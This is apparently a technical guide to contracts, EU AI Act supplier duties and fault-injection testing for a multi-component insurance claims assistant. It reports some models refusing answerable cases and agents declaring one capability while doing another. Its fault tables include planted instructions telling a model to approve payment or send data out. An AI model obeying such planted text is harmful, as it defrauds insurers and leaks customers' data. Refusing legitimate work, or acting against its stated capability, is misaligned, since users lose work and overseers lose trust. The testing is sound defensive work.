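R06 covers the most important requirement, that the search service returns the deciding clause, but only as a rate. No search service can guarantee the right clause every time, and at a rate of 97%, about one claim in 33 would reach the drafting model without it.

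R07 applies to the developer's own software, which passes data between the two components and could drop or alter some of it. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) give the example of a payment gateway that approves a transfer to a merchant's alias, which an adapter then replaces with a bank account number. If the adapter inserts an attacker's account instead, its signature on the result is still valid, because the signature proves only who produced the message. Their contracts therefore list the fields that a component must preserve and the changes it may make, with a way to check each change. A contract could, for example, allow the developer's software to change the layout of a clause but not its wording.

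The link from Firm A would also need to separate verified facts from guesses, as Song requires of every handoff. The customer wrote that the family was away for six weeks. If Firm A's model turns this into "unoccupied home", that is a guess, since a relative may have stayed there, and it should be labelled as a guess for the next component.

### Soft limits and recovery

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* uses three numbers, p, δ and k, to define when a component keeps its contract. First, the probability that the component breaks no hard limit during a session must be at least p. Second, there must also be a probability of at least p that whenever the share of soft limits it meets falls below 1 − δ, it gets back to that level within k steps. If δ is 0.1, a component can miss one soft limit in ten without having to recover.

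In Bhardwaj's example, a component that complies at each step with probability 0.99 has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a breach. If recovery repairs 95% of breaches, the chance of ending the session with every breach repaired is at least 95%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. The second figure also counts a repaired breach as a success, which is reasonable for a late response but not for a leak of personal data, so rules against such leaks have to be hard limits.

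Recovery can also do harm if it means loosening a limit after a breach. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to contracts that allow this, because an attacker could cause breaches on purpose until the limit no longer protected anything. An overly strict limit is the safer mistake, since a person can later approve a valid request that it blocked, while an overly loose one may let through a fraud that nobody can undo. The objection is sound, but it does not apply to other forms of recovery in Bhardwaj's framework, such as changing the prompt, reducing the component's autonomy and calling a human. R12 to R14 do not change the limits. If R11 proves too tight, the two firms can change it in a new version of the contract.

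Recovery also needs an end point. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a tool returned a malformed response and the software retried all weekend, which cost $2,400. R13 limits retries to two.

Before either firm agrees to the contract, the developer should look at real responses. Song points out that companies write requirements from a source's documented format, but the actual records have missing fields, mixed units and blanks with several possible meanings. A few hundred trial searches could show, for instance, that older policies have no version number, which would make R03 and R08 fail on the first day. Song illustrates the method with a small test suite and an invented case but ran no controlled experiment, so its benefits over less formal specifications remain unmeasured.

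### When contracts fit together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* sets four conditions for joining two components. If these conditions hold and each component satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies a combined contract.

1. **Types match (C1).** The downstream component must accept every type of output that the upstream one can produce. The drafting model expects a list of clauses with numbers and versions, and R03 provides it.
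2. **Guarantees discharge assumptions (C2).** The upstream guarantees and the handoff rules must together imply everything that the downstream component assumes. Firm B's old promise of "up to 20 relevant clauses" met C1, because the drafting model accepts a list of clauses. It failed C2, because 20 clauses could exceed 2,400 words. With R04, R07 and R09 in force, the drafting model receives all the clauses that Firm B's service judged relevant, or does not run.
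3. **Permissions do not conflict (C3).** No action that one component's rules allow may be one that the next component's rules forbid. If Firm B lets its service add definitions from the web, but the insurer forbids the drafting model to use any text from outside the policy, the contracts conflict.
4. **Recovery leaves a valid state (C4).** After the upstream component recovers from a fault, its output must still meet the downstream component's preconditions. If Firm B's service switches to a backup index when the main one fails, the backup must hold the right version of each policy. A backup from last month could restore the service and break R08.

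C1 and C2 come from established work on software contracts, and Bhardwaj added C3 and C4. Taken literally, C3 is too strict, because it requires the downstream component to be allowed every action the upstream one is allowed. Firm B's service, for example, has to search the insurer's documents, but the developer may have good reason to forbid the drafting model from doing so. It is more sensible to apply C3 only to actions whose results cross the interface.

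The problem with R06 also affects C2. The drafting model assumes that the deciding clause is present, and a 97% rate does not logically imply that it is. The four conditions support a strict yes-or-no conclusion. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) stresses that guarantees that hold only with some probability also require an assumption about independent failures. This assumption matters when the developer calculates a reliability figure for the whole chain.

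The developer can check C1 from sample responses, but C3 and C4 depend on Firm B's internal rules and backup arrangements, which only Firm B can disclose. Bhardwaj's benchmark includes 50 scenarios that test the conditions on a three-stage loan-processing chain. The scenarios use synthetic records and no live model, so they can show whether software detects a conflict between written contracts, but not how often real suppliers' services would conflict.

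### Evidence from 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy collected 150 reports of failures in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from public post-mortems and the issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports dating from January 2024 to December 2025. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. They excluded external failures, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made them worse. They coded the incidents independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84) after two rounds of reconciling differences. They identified 23 types of failure and grouped them into five classes by where each failure began.

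| Class | Incidents | Share | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25% | The index is out of date after a model or data update |
| Generation | 31 | 21% | The model invents details when its input is poor |
| Tool | 29 | 19% | A slow outside service holds up other requests |
| Orchestration | 28 | 19% | The controlling software retries without end |
| Integration | 24 | 16% | A value changes type between two components |

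In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 22% of incidents, the output had a valid format but the wrong meaning.

The researchers then built a six-component test system and injected 23 faults, one of each type. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Three of the safeguards act at interfaces. A typed interface checks every message against a schema as the system runs. A quality gate scores an output before the next component can use it; the gate after the retriever required an average similarity score above 0.62. A circuit breaker stops calls to a component after repeated failures, here five in 30 seconds, and sends a prepared fallback response instead.

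| Safeguard | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | Number of integration failures | 92% lower |
| Circuit breakers | Average number of components a fault reached | 89% lower (from 3.8 to 0.4) |
| Quality gates | Share of silent failures caught before they reached users | 73% |

The 92% reduction applies only to the integration class, which contains 24 of the 150 incidents. If the same reduction held for those incidents, typed interfaces would have prevented about 22 of them, or 15% of the total. That estimate may be too high, because five of the 24 involved components using up a shared request limit, which a type check has no obvious way to prevent. But typed interfaces might also catch some failures in other classes, such as the eight in which a tool's data format changed.

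Circuit breakers made faults spread less far, but the first component still failed, so the 89% is not a share of failures prevented either. The breakers also have to monitor output quality. Paul and Nandy note that most AI failures return the standard code for success, so a breaker that counted only error codes would not open for them.

A gate set at 0.62 would probably have caught the mismatched embedding models on the first day, when the average score fell to 0.41. It would not have caught the missing exclusion clause, because the 12 clauses that reached the drafting model were all relevant. The relevance score covers only the clauses that arrive, so the developer also needs the count in R04 to detect missing ones.

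Typed interfaces added a delay of 5–15 milliseconds at each boundary, and quality gates added a median of 120 milliseconds per request. Neither delay would matter to an insurer that takes hours to settle a claim. The percentages come from a single test system, and the researchers present them as a guide to which safeguards are useful. The incident counts are also limited, because the company reports came from a small number of organisations and the public reports came mostly from users of two popular toolkits.

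### What to obtain from a supplier

The contract covers each response. The developer also needs information from Firm B to test the service and keep the tests up to date, and needs a substitute for any information Firm B withholds.

| Item | What to ask Firm B for | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Conditions that make the search worse, such as scanned pages or very long policies | A list from the developer's own tests and incidents |
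| Test results | Scores, with the method, the data and the version that Firm B tested | Scores on the developer's own 500 past claims |
| Version identifiers | Names for the search model and the index in every response | The date and time of each response, with a stored copy |
| Test access | A separate account for test searches, including on the next version before release | Test searches on the live service |
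| Notice of change | Warning before any change to the number, order, format or meaning of the clauses | Regular checks for changes in behaviour |

An overall score is of limited use unless the developer also knows when performance drops. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests that suppliers share average performance, how it varies between inputs and over time, and what may cause it to deteriorate. Schnurr also recommends that anything a supplier publishes should state which version it describes.

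Firm B has to notify the developer of changes unprompted, because the developer can't ask about a change it doesn't know about, so Firm B needs to keep a list of customers to notify. The developer can request test results when it needs them. The contract should also give the developer a way to obtain records for a particular search, as R14 does.

Information also has to go the other way. Firm B can't describe the risks its service poses in insurance claims unless someone tells it about the cap on the drafting model's input.

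### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

For some systems, EU law will require suppliers to help. The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, broadly the firm that puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among its examples of high-risk uses. The Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an assistant for home insurance claims probably falls outside it. But if the developer adapted the same chain to price health insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, and its suppliers would come under Article 25.

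The EU amended the article in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, contains two duties to cooperate.

| | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A firm rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another AI system a high-risk purpose | A supplier's system, model, tool, service or other component is part of a high-risk system |
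| Who must help | The original provider of the system | The third-party supplier |
| How the duty works | The Act imposes it directly | The provider and the supplier must specify the help in a written agreement |
| What it covers | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | The information, access and assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act |
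| Exception | The original provider has clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use | The supplier offers the component publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose AI model |

If Firm A sold a complete office assistant and the developer turned it into a tool for pricing health insurance, paragraph 2 would apply. The developer would become the provider of the new system, and Firm A would have to hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. Firm A could avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not convert the assistant to a high-risk use. If Firm A only supplied a model that the developer built into its own system, paragraph 4 would apply, and the two firms would have to write down what help Firm A will give.

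The amended paragraph 2 therefore mentions failure modes and test access, and its documentation may include test results. Paragraph 4 names no specific documents and refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Neither paragraph expressly mentions version identifiers or notice of change, so a developer who wants them should include them in the agreement.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include insurance pricing, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

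Official guidance on Article 25 also appears to be missing. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, but the Commission does not seem to have issued them by early December 2026. The draft it released on 19 May deals with which systems count as high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Article 25 also allows, but does not require, the AI Office, the Commission's body for implementing the Act, to recommend voluntary model terms for supplier contracts. No such terms appear to exist yet.

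### Passing information along existing contracts

Paragraph 4 describes an agreement between the provider and a supplier, but many of the firms behind a system have no contact with its provider. If Firm A rents its model from another company, the developer may not know that company's name, and the company may not know that its model helps price insurance. Schnurr wrote about this problem for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, shortly before the amended text took effect.

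Schnurr compares two arrangements. In the first, which is the more natural reading of paragraph 4, the developer signs an agreement with every firm whose work reaches its system. In the second, which Schnurr prefers, information follows the existing contracts, so the developer would ask Firm A, and Firm A would get what it needed from the company that owns the model. This requires fewer agreements, and each firm deals with suppliers it already knows. If Firm A changes its model supplier, it can arrange to get information from the new one, and the developer does not have to find that company.

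This arrangement is weak because the developer learns only what Firm A obtains and chooses to pass on. Schnurr acknowledges that the law largely fails to specify what a supplier must request from its own suppliers, and calls for guidance. Another of Schnurr's recommendations would widen this gap by limiting the duties in paragraph 4 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The company that owns Firm A's model would then owe the developer nothing under that paragraph. It would still have to provide the general documentation that the Act requires from makers of general-purpose models, but Schnurr accepts that this may not be enough for a high-risk use.

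Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. The Act contains such an exception in paragraph 2 but not in paragraph 4. The proposal would protect small suppliers from duties they never expected, but it could leave developers without the help that the Act is meant to secure. CERRE discloses that members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input. Some of these companies supply AI components and would benefit from narrower duties, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

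Suppliers mainly worry that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Test results may also help competitors, and vulnerability details may help attackers. Schnurr proposes three channels for sharing information, depending on how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts, such as what the component is for, and share test results with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material would go to a regulator or an independent firm, which would check it without passing it on. A developer could then learn that someone had examined Firm B's security without seeing the details. But Schnurr notes that paragraph 4, which describes help for the provider, currently gives no separate legal basis for sending information to anyone else.

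Schnurr would limit the burden on suppliers by requiring each request to relate to a specific duty under the Act. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more a provider could ask. The developer could therefore ask Firm B a good deal about missed clauses, but little about how it trains its staff.

None of these arrangements works well for services that an agent finds while it is running. An agent might look up a building regulation through a search engine that the developer never chose. The developer can't sign an agreement in advance with a firm it hasn't identified, and the search engine's owner has no reason to know that the query concerns a high-risk system. The open-source exception seldom helps, because most web services are free to use but not open source. Schnurr would place such services outside paragraph 4, so their owners would not have an impractical duty to meet,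 but the developer would have no help from a supplier.

Some agents choose other agents from descriptions that those agents' owners publish. Red Hat warns in *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) that an agent may declare one capability and carry out another, and that nothing in the chain of delegation detects the difference. Red Hat has built a tool that tests agents against their declarations and examines records of what they do. A developer with a high-risk system could more simply restrict its agent to services the developer has already tested. For any other service, the developer can only run its own checks on each response, and these will catch a wrong format or a late reply far more reliably than a plausible wrong answer.

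## Testing a component while its upstream inputs vary

The developer can use the checks in an interface contract to see whether a response from Firm B's service is complete, current and on time. But some poor responses pass these checks, such as those from the occasional search that misses the deciding clause. The developer therefore has to test how the model behaves on the inputs its suppliers might send, including bad ones.

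### Three sources of test input

The developer can write test inputs by hand, replay stored outputs of the upstream components, or call those components live during the test.

| Source | What stays fixed | Main costs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made cases | Everything the drafting model reads | Experts' time | Can the model handle this particular situation? |
| Recorded outputs, replayed | The clauses Firm B's service returned on a certain day | Storage, care of customers' data, fresh recordings | Has a change to the model or its prompt altered its results on realistic inputs? |
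| Live components | Only the customers' messages | Suppliers' fees, waiting time, results that may not repeat | How well does the chain work today? |

Hand-made cases are the only way to test a situation that has not yet arisen, such as policy wording that takes effect next year. But they can differ from the inputs the model receives in production. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) proposes measuring this difference.

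Recordings close most of that gap. *SciHazard* (2026) stores each search response under the exact query, the search settings and a date limit, so later runs get the same evidence at no cost. Recordings go out of date, though not always quickly. *Still Fresh?* (2026) checked 203 programming questions against a later copy of the source documents and found that it still supported 202 of them. An insurer's policies change on known dates, so the developer can record again after each revision.

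Results from live tests are harder to interpret. *EverydayBench* (2026) repeatedly judged an AI agent's fixed answers to 77 tasks against current web pages, and the mean score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% in 30 days. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) re-ran three models after five days with their randomness setting at zero, and 46.5% of the questions near the pass mark switched between passing and failing. Its author attributes this to drift in live services and erratic use of tools. A live test also covers only the changes that happen while it runs. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that waiting for websites to change meaningfully is impractical because it takes so long.

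For most comparisons, the developer should replay recordings. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that combines replay with live calls. It records an agent's normal run, then repeats the run with one tool response altered. It answers from the recording as long as the agent makes the same requests as before, and switches to live calls once the agent makes a new one. The claims assistant needs the same arrangement when the developer replaces Firm A's model, because the new model writes different queries that have no stored responses. The software then has to call Firm B's service and record the result.

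### Building the variation

Replaying good recordings shows only how the model handles good inputs. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues more generally that fixed document collections make a test reproducible, but that a claim of robustness needs results across a declared set of conditions.

1. **Record a baseline.** Choose 200 past claims with known correct decisions. Store the message, queries and clauses for each, and run the drafting model on them unaltered.
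2. **Swap the upstream model.** Have two other models write the queries in place of Firm A's, and store the clauses that come back. This imitates an update at Firm A.
3. **Reword the upstream prompt.** Ask for the queries in four other ways, for instance with a tighter length limit. This imitates a change to a hidden prompt.
4. **Inject retrieval faults.** Alter the stored clauses in a known way and leave everything else alone.
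5. **Compare.** Set each altered run beside the baseline run for the same claim.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an upstream output. Nilayam and Nayak used perturbations to test a company's conversational assistant. They swapped four prompts into the query-writing step and forced certain upstream fields to chosen values. Sometimes a field already had the chosen value, so nothing changed. They kept those runs as a control, because any difference in them had to come from something else.

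Step 4 is a form of fault injection, in which engineers put a known error into a system to see how it responds. The table shows six retrieval faults applied to the case of the family whose home stood empty for six weeks.

| Fault | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document missing | Remove the exclusion for empty homes and add the next clause in the ranking | Refer the claim to the employee |
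| Irrelevant documents | Replace all the clauses with clauses about theft | Refer the claim |
| Contradictory documents | Add a second version of the exclusion with a limit of 60 days | Point out the conflict and refer the claim |
| Outdated document | Substitute last year's exclusion, with its old date | Notice the date and refer the claim |
| Reordered documents | Shuffle the clauses | Reach the same decision as before |
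| Planted instructions | Insert a sentence into a clause that orders the model to approve payment | Ignore the sentence and apply the policy |

The developer has to decide before the test which responses count as correct, because researchers define them differently. According to *RARE* (2025), a robust model that knows an answer without any documents should still give it when the documents are wrong. That standard suits general knowledge, but the drafting model cannot know a customer's policy from its training. If it guesses the exclusion correctly when the clause is missing, the insurer has still made a decision without evidence.

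The developer also has to check that each fault is present. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced correct answers in passages with wrong ones and used a text search to confirm that the correct answers were gone. A manual review of 200 replacements still found 26 that did not fit the passage, which could have made the fault easier to notice. Similarly, if a developer removes a clause from a policy, a summary page may still repeat it, so the information would still be available.

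### How models respond to retrieval faults

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested five models, released between 2024 and early 2026, on 700 multiple-choice exam questions. They had a language model write a short reference article for each question, then 12 corrupted versions of it, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. All the versions were stored in one index, and a label on each determined whether the search service considered it. The retriever therefore stayed the same while the condition of the documents changed. Across 15 conditions, the models gave 52,500 answers.

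The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "wrong fact" column, the articles contain a wrong answer presented as correct, much as outdated documents do. In the "contradiction" column, they contain a wrong answer, stated as fact, that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Both columns average the three levels of severity. For "mixed", the search covered all the versions, and about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupted.

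| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Wrong fact | Contradiction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

The models score within 1.4 percentage points of one another when the retrieved documents are clean, but their scores span almost 48 points when the documents contain wrong facts. A developer who tested only good retrieval would therefore see no reason to prefer any of them. A model's own knowledge does not predict how well it handles wrong documents, since Qwen3-32B does better than Opus 4.6 without retrieval but far worse when the documents are wrong.

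In this experiment, material labeled irrelevant lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on average. But the milder "irrelevant" articles apparently still contained the answer, since Llama answered about 96% of questions correctly with them, compared with 42% with no documents. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of documents that are truly off the subject.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced retrieved passages at random, which removes evidence. As the share of replaced passages rose from 10% to 30%, a score for overlap with the correct answer fell gradually from 0.548 to 0.442, with no sudden failure.

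Setiawan tested three small models on the same questions with missing and with misleading evidence. For missing evidence, the models received five passages on the subject that did not contain the answer. For misleading evidence, they received one passage altered to support a wrong answer and four that contained no answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence, and most of those answers repeated the wrong answer from the altered passage.

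Setiawan's explanation is that the model is instructed to judge whether it has enough information, and a misleading passage seems to provide enough. One remedy was to ask the model the same question without documents and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the answer rate to 13.3% on questions with misleading passages, but also reduced it from 79.3% to 33.4% on questions with good evidence. The remedy would not help the insurer, because a model without documents has no information about the customer's policy.

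Other studies found much less caution when evidence was missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such cases. They also refused up to 29.7% of cases with sufficient documents. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from 400 questions in each of three datasets, and systems that could run multiple searches refused 77% to 83% of the time. Setiawan required every reply to include a field for the decision to answer or abstain, which may have made abstaining easier. Because these results vary so much, the developer can't rely on published figures for how often a model abstains when clauses are missing and has to measure this on the drafting model with its actual prompt.

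Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on 12 kinds of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The results below are averages over the five set-ups.

| Fault in the tool's response | Scenarios passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Empty result with no error | 4.2 |
| Answer on the wrong subject | 4.6 |
| Outdated data | 5.0 |
| Contradictory data | 5.2 |
| Timeout | 8.6 |
| Error message | 9.4 |
| Planted instruction | 10.0 |
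| Planted instruction to send data out | 7.8 |

The agents handled obvious faults well but handled plausible, faulty data poorly. In one scenario, they had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure with the year clearly marked. Three of the five agents reported it as current. Retrying helped the weakest agent with timeouts and errors but did little for outdated data. The perfect score for planted instructions is weak evidence because it comes from only ten scenarios and the score for instructions to send data out was lower.

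There is less evidence on reordering. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) mentions a method called Stable-RAG, which shuffles a fixed set of documents and measures how much the answers change. The developer can easily do this with stored clauses, and should keep the 3,000-word cap in place because the order determined which clauses the software dropped.

A model can fail a fault test without having seen evidence of the fault. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave agents false information in 1,191 runs of shopping and airline tasks, using five 2026 models. In one fault, the booking system reported that it had changed a flight when it hadn't. The agents could discover this by looking up the booking again. In the main set of runs, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 cases. In only 17 of those 101 cases, the agent had seen the unchanged booking beforehand.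 In another 27 it saw the booking afterwards, and in 57 it never looked.

The drafting model cannot look anything up, so it can detect a fault only from evidence in its input. For each test with an outdated clause, the developer should record whether the clause carried a date. If the model fails on a dated clause, it missed the date. No model could detect that an undated clause is outdated, so the remedy in that case is to enforce rule R03, which requires Firm B to supply the date.

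### Choosing among the combinations

Upstream changes can also occur together. Three query-writing models, four retrieval states and five prompts give the developer 60 combinations. Testing 200 claims three times in each combination would take 36,000 drafts. Some combinations will deliver identical clauses to the drafting model, and the developer needs to test those inputs only once. Wan and Wang (2026) planned 661,500 tests per model in *M3-Test* but found only 384,069 different inputs among them.

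The smallest sensible test set is the baseline arrangement plus each variant that differs from it by one change. It has ten cells: the baseline, two other rewriters, three faulty retrieval states and four other prompts. This set can't reveal a failure that occurs only when two things change at once.

A pairwise covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. Here it needs 20 cells, one for each of the 4 × 5 pairs of retrieval state and prompt. The developer rotates the three rewriters through these cells so that each rewriter is also tested with every retrieval state and every prompt. Free programs such as PICT build arrays for larger problems. Completing an array can take many tests when some settings can't occur together. *SeqTG* (2026) found that standard tools used about 40% of their tests on the last 10% of pairs. A developer short of money could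 reasonably stop before covering those last pairs.

Wan and Wang measured how many failures are missed by testing input changes one at a time. They asked vision models questions about images while blurring or darkening the image and misspelling the question, applying these changes alone and in 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, the models got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined changes failed, so the failures were rare but spread over many questions. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers reran the tests.

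With 25 further tests per question, covering arrays found 53–57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. This ranking makes sense because a covering array gives all pairs equal weight, while past failures show where a system is weak, but retrieval faults may combine differently from blurred images. For the claims assistant, the developer could run the ten single-change cells on every claim, then the cells that caused most failures in earlier versions, and use the covering array to look for unexpected failures.

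### Repeated runs and paired comparison

A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so an evaluator who runs each claim only once can mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the perturbation. Ning and Li measured both. They asked 400 questions twice before and twice after enlarging a document index sevenfold, using the same model and prompt. Answers from the two indexes differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but answers from the same index differed 10.9% of the time, so the larger index accounts for only the remaining 10.25 percentage points. Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

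The developer should therefore run each claim at least twice in each condition, and compare conditions on the same claims. Suppose the drafting model passes 180 of 200 claims with the original prompt at Firm A and 170 with a reworded one. If the two groups contained different claims, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be about 3.3 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance. Now suppose the claims are the same, and 16 fail under both prompts, 4 fail only with the original and 14 fail only with the new one. Because the other 182 claims have the same result under both prompts, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

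Repeats and rewordings of one claim are not independent evidence. If the developer runs 200 claims five times, the sample is still 200 claims, and the error calculation has to treat each claim's runs as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Repeats still help because averaging over them reduces the noise from variation between a model's own answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Any model that grades the drafts also has to stay the same throughout.

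### Reporting results by condition

Suppose that the drafting model passes 92% of cases with good retrieval, 61% with the deciding clause missing and 48% with contradictory clauses. To get an overall pass rate, the developer weights each figure by how often that condition occurs. If Firm B's service returns good clauses for 90% of claims, omits the deciding clause for 7% and returns contradictory clauses for 3%, the overall rate is:

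0.90 × 92% + 0.07 × 61% + 0.03 × 48% = 88.5%

Firm B then changes its retriever, and the mix becomes 75%, 20% and 5%:

0.75 × 92% + 0.20 × 61% + 0.05 × 48% = 83.6%

The overall rate fell by 4.9 points although the drafting model did not change. A developer with only the overall figures might spend weeks adjusting the model's prompt. The separate rates show that the extra missing clauses account for about 4 points of the fall and the extra contradictions for the rest.

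Separate pass rates for each condition also save the developer from repeating the whole test. The drafting model responds only to the input it receives, so its pass rate within a condition should not depend on how common that condition is. After a change at Firm B, the developer needs only the new mix of conditions, which a claims handler can estimate by sorting a sample of live responses. If the three pass rates are exact, the developer can estimate the overall rate to within about 2 points from a sample of 200. Another insurer with a different search service could use the same three rates with its own mix, provided its claims were similar.

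The calculation fails if responses fall into a condition that nobody listed. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents answer only in part, where a model should answer one part and abstain on the other. A customer might ask about both the ceiling and a hotel bill when the clauses cover only the ceiling. The developer measured rates for good retrieval and for a missing clause, and neither rate applies to this case. The claims handler should therefore have a category for "none of these". If it contains 6% of responses, the developer knows the overall rate only to within a range of 6 points.

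A single response can also contain both good and bad documents, and this combination needs its own test. In Yang's experiment, if 21% of responses from the mixed index had been entirely clean and the rest divided evenly among the 12 kinds of corrupted article, weighting the separate results would have predicted 82% for DeepSeek R1 and 68% for Llama. The actual figures were 91% and 75%, and the prediction was 3 to 9 points too low for all five models. Yang and colleagues suggest that models partly recover when some clean evidence is still available.

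The cases within a condition can change too. If the old retriever missed clauses mainly in long, complicated policies and the new one also misses them in simple policies, the 61% would describe a different group of claims. In Setiawan's study, the questions that allowed a convincing false answer were easier than the rest. With good evidence, accuracy on them was 22.6 points higher in one dataset and 10.7 points higher in the other. The wording of a fault also affects scores. In Yang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% with moderate contradictions but about 56% with subtle or obvious ones.

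A shift of this kind affects the overall rate most when it occurs in the most common condition. With the new mix, a fall from 48% to 38% on contradictory clauses would lower the overall rate by only half a point, but a fall from 92% to 88% on good retrieval would lower it by 3 points. The developer can check for such shifts by running the drafting model on a fresh sample of claims with the new retriever. A result far from 83.6% would mean that the separate rates no longer hold or that the list of conditions is incomplete.

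### Generating tests from expected behaviour

Fault injection varies what the suppliers send, but the developer also needs a wide range of claims to apply the faults to. Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, generate test cases from a description of what the system is for. They borrow a format from software engineering in which each test specification names a scenario, its context, what the user asks and what the system should do. For the claims assistant, one might read:

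- **Scenario:** Damage in an empty home.
- **Given:** The policy excludes water damage after 30 days.
- **When:** The customer mentions a six-week absence but does not say that the home was empty.
- **Then:** The draft cites the exclusion and asks whether anyone stayed there.

A language model first writes 300 specifications, and an algorithm selects 30 that differ from one another and together draw on as many documents as possible. The researchers then drop those that the available documents can't support, which usually leaves 10 to 15. For each remaining specification, software links related documents through the names they share, and a language model uses the linked documents to write ten conversations of seven questions each. Automatic checks and human reviewers remove faulty questions. The method uses only the inputs and outputs of the system under test, so it works even when suppliers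 disclose nothing.

The researchers tested assistants for celebrity trivia, sports trivia and airline customers, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The celebrity assistant failed 24.6% of the time on QuAC, a set of questions written by people, but the same set-up failed 63.2% on generated questions about celebrities' influence on politics. The airline assistant failed 78.6% of questions about flights that cross time zones. These results support the argument that a fixed benchmark's average can hide particular weaknesses.

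This comparison sets one difficult scenario against the average for a whole benchmark, so it does not show that the generated tests are more than twice as hard. In a fairer comparison, both sets of questions came from the same documents and people graded the answers. The celebrity assistant failed 32.2% of the generated questions and 22.3% of QuAC's, while the sports assistant failed 44.0% and 32.2%. On celebrities' early lives, however, QuAC's questions had the higher failure rate.

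A harder test is not necessarily more realistic. Ten people who reviewed the airline specifications judged 84% of them realistic but only 65% relevant. The developer should therefore report failures separately for each scenario, and use real claims to estimate how often each scenario occurs before calculating an overall failure rate. Experienced claims handlers would also have to check the expected answers, because a sound draft would be marked as a failure if the expected answer were wrong. Annotators rated only 81% of the generated celebrity answers correct before human review.

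## Measuring how errors spread and finding the part at fault

Pass rates for each condition show only how well the drafting model handles good and bad clauses. To learn how much of a change at Firm A would reach the final draft, the developer has to compare runs of the whole chain. Finding which firm caused a particular wrong payment requires tracing the failed run back to where it went wrong.

### How QUIVER measures the spread of a change

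Nilayam and Nayak, whose perturbations of a company assistant are described in the previous section, built the QUIVER framework to measure how far a change spreads through a chain. QUIVER compares two runs of the chain and calculates how much each component's output differs between them. The method has five steps.

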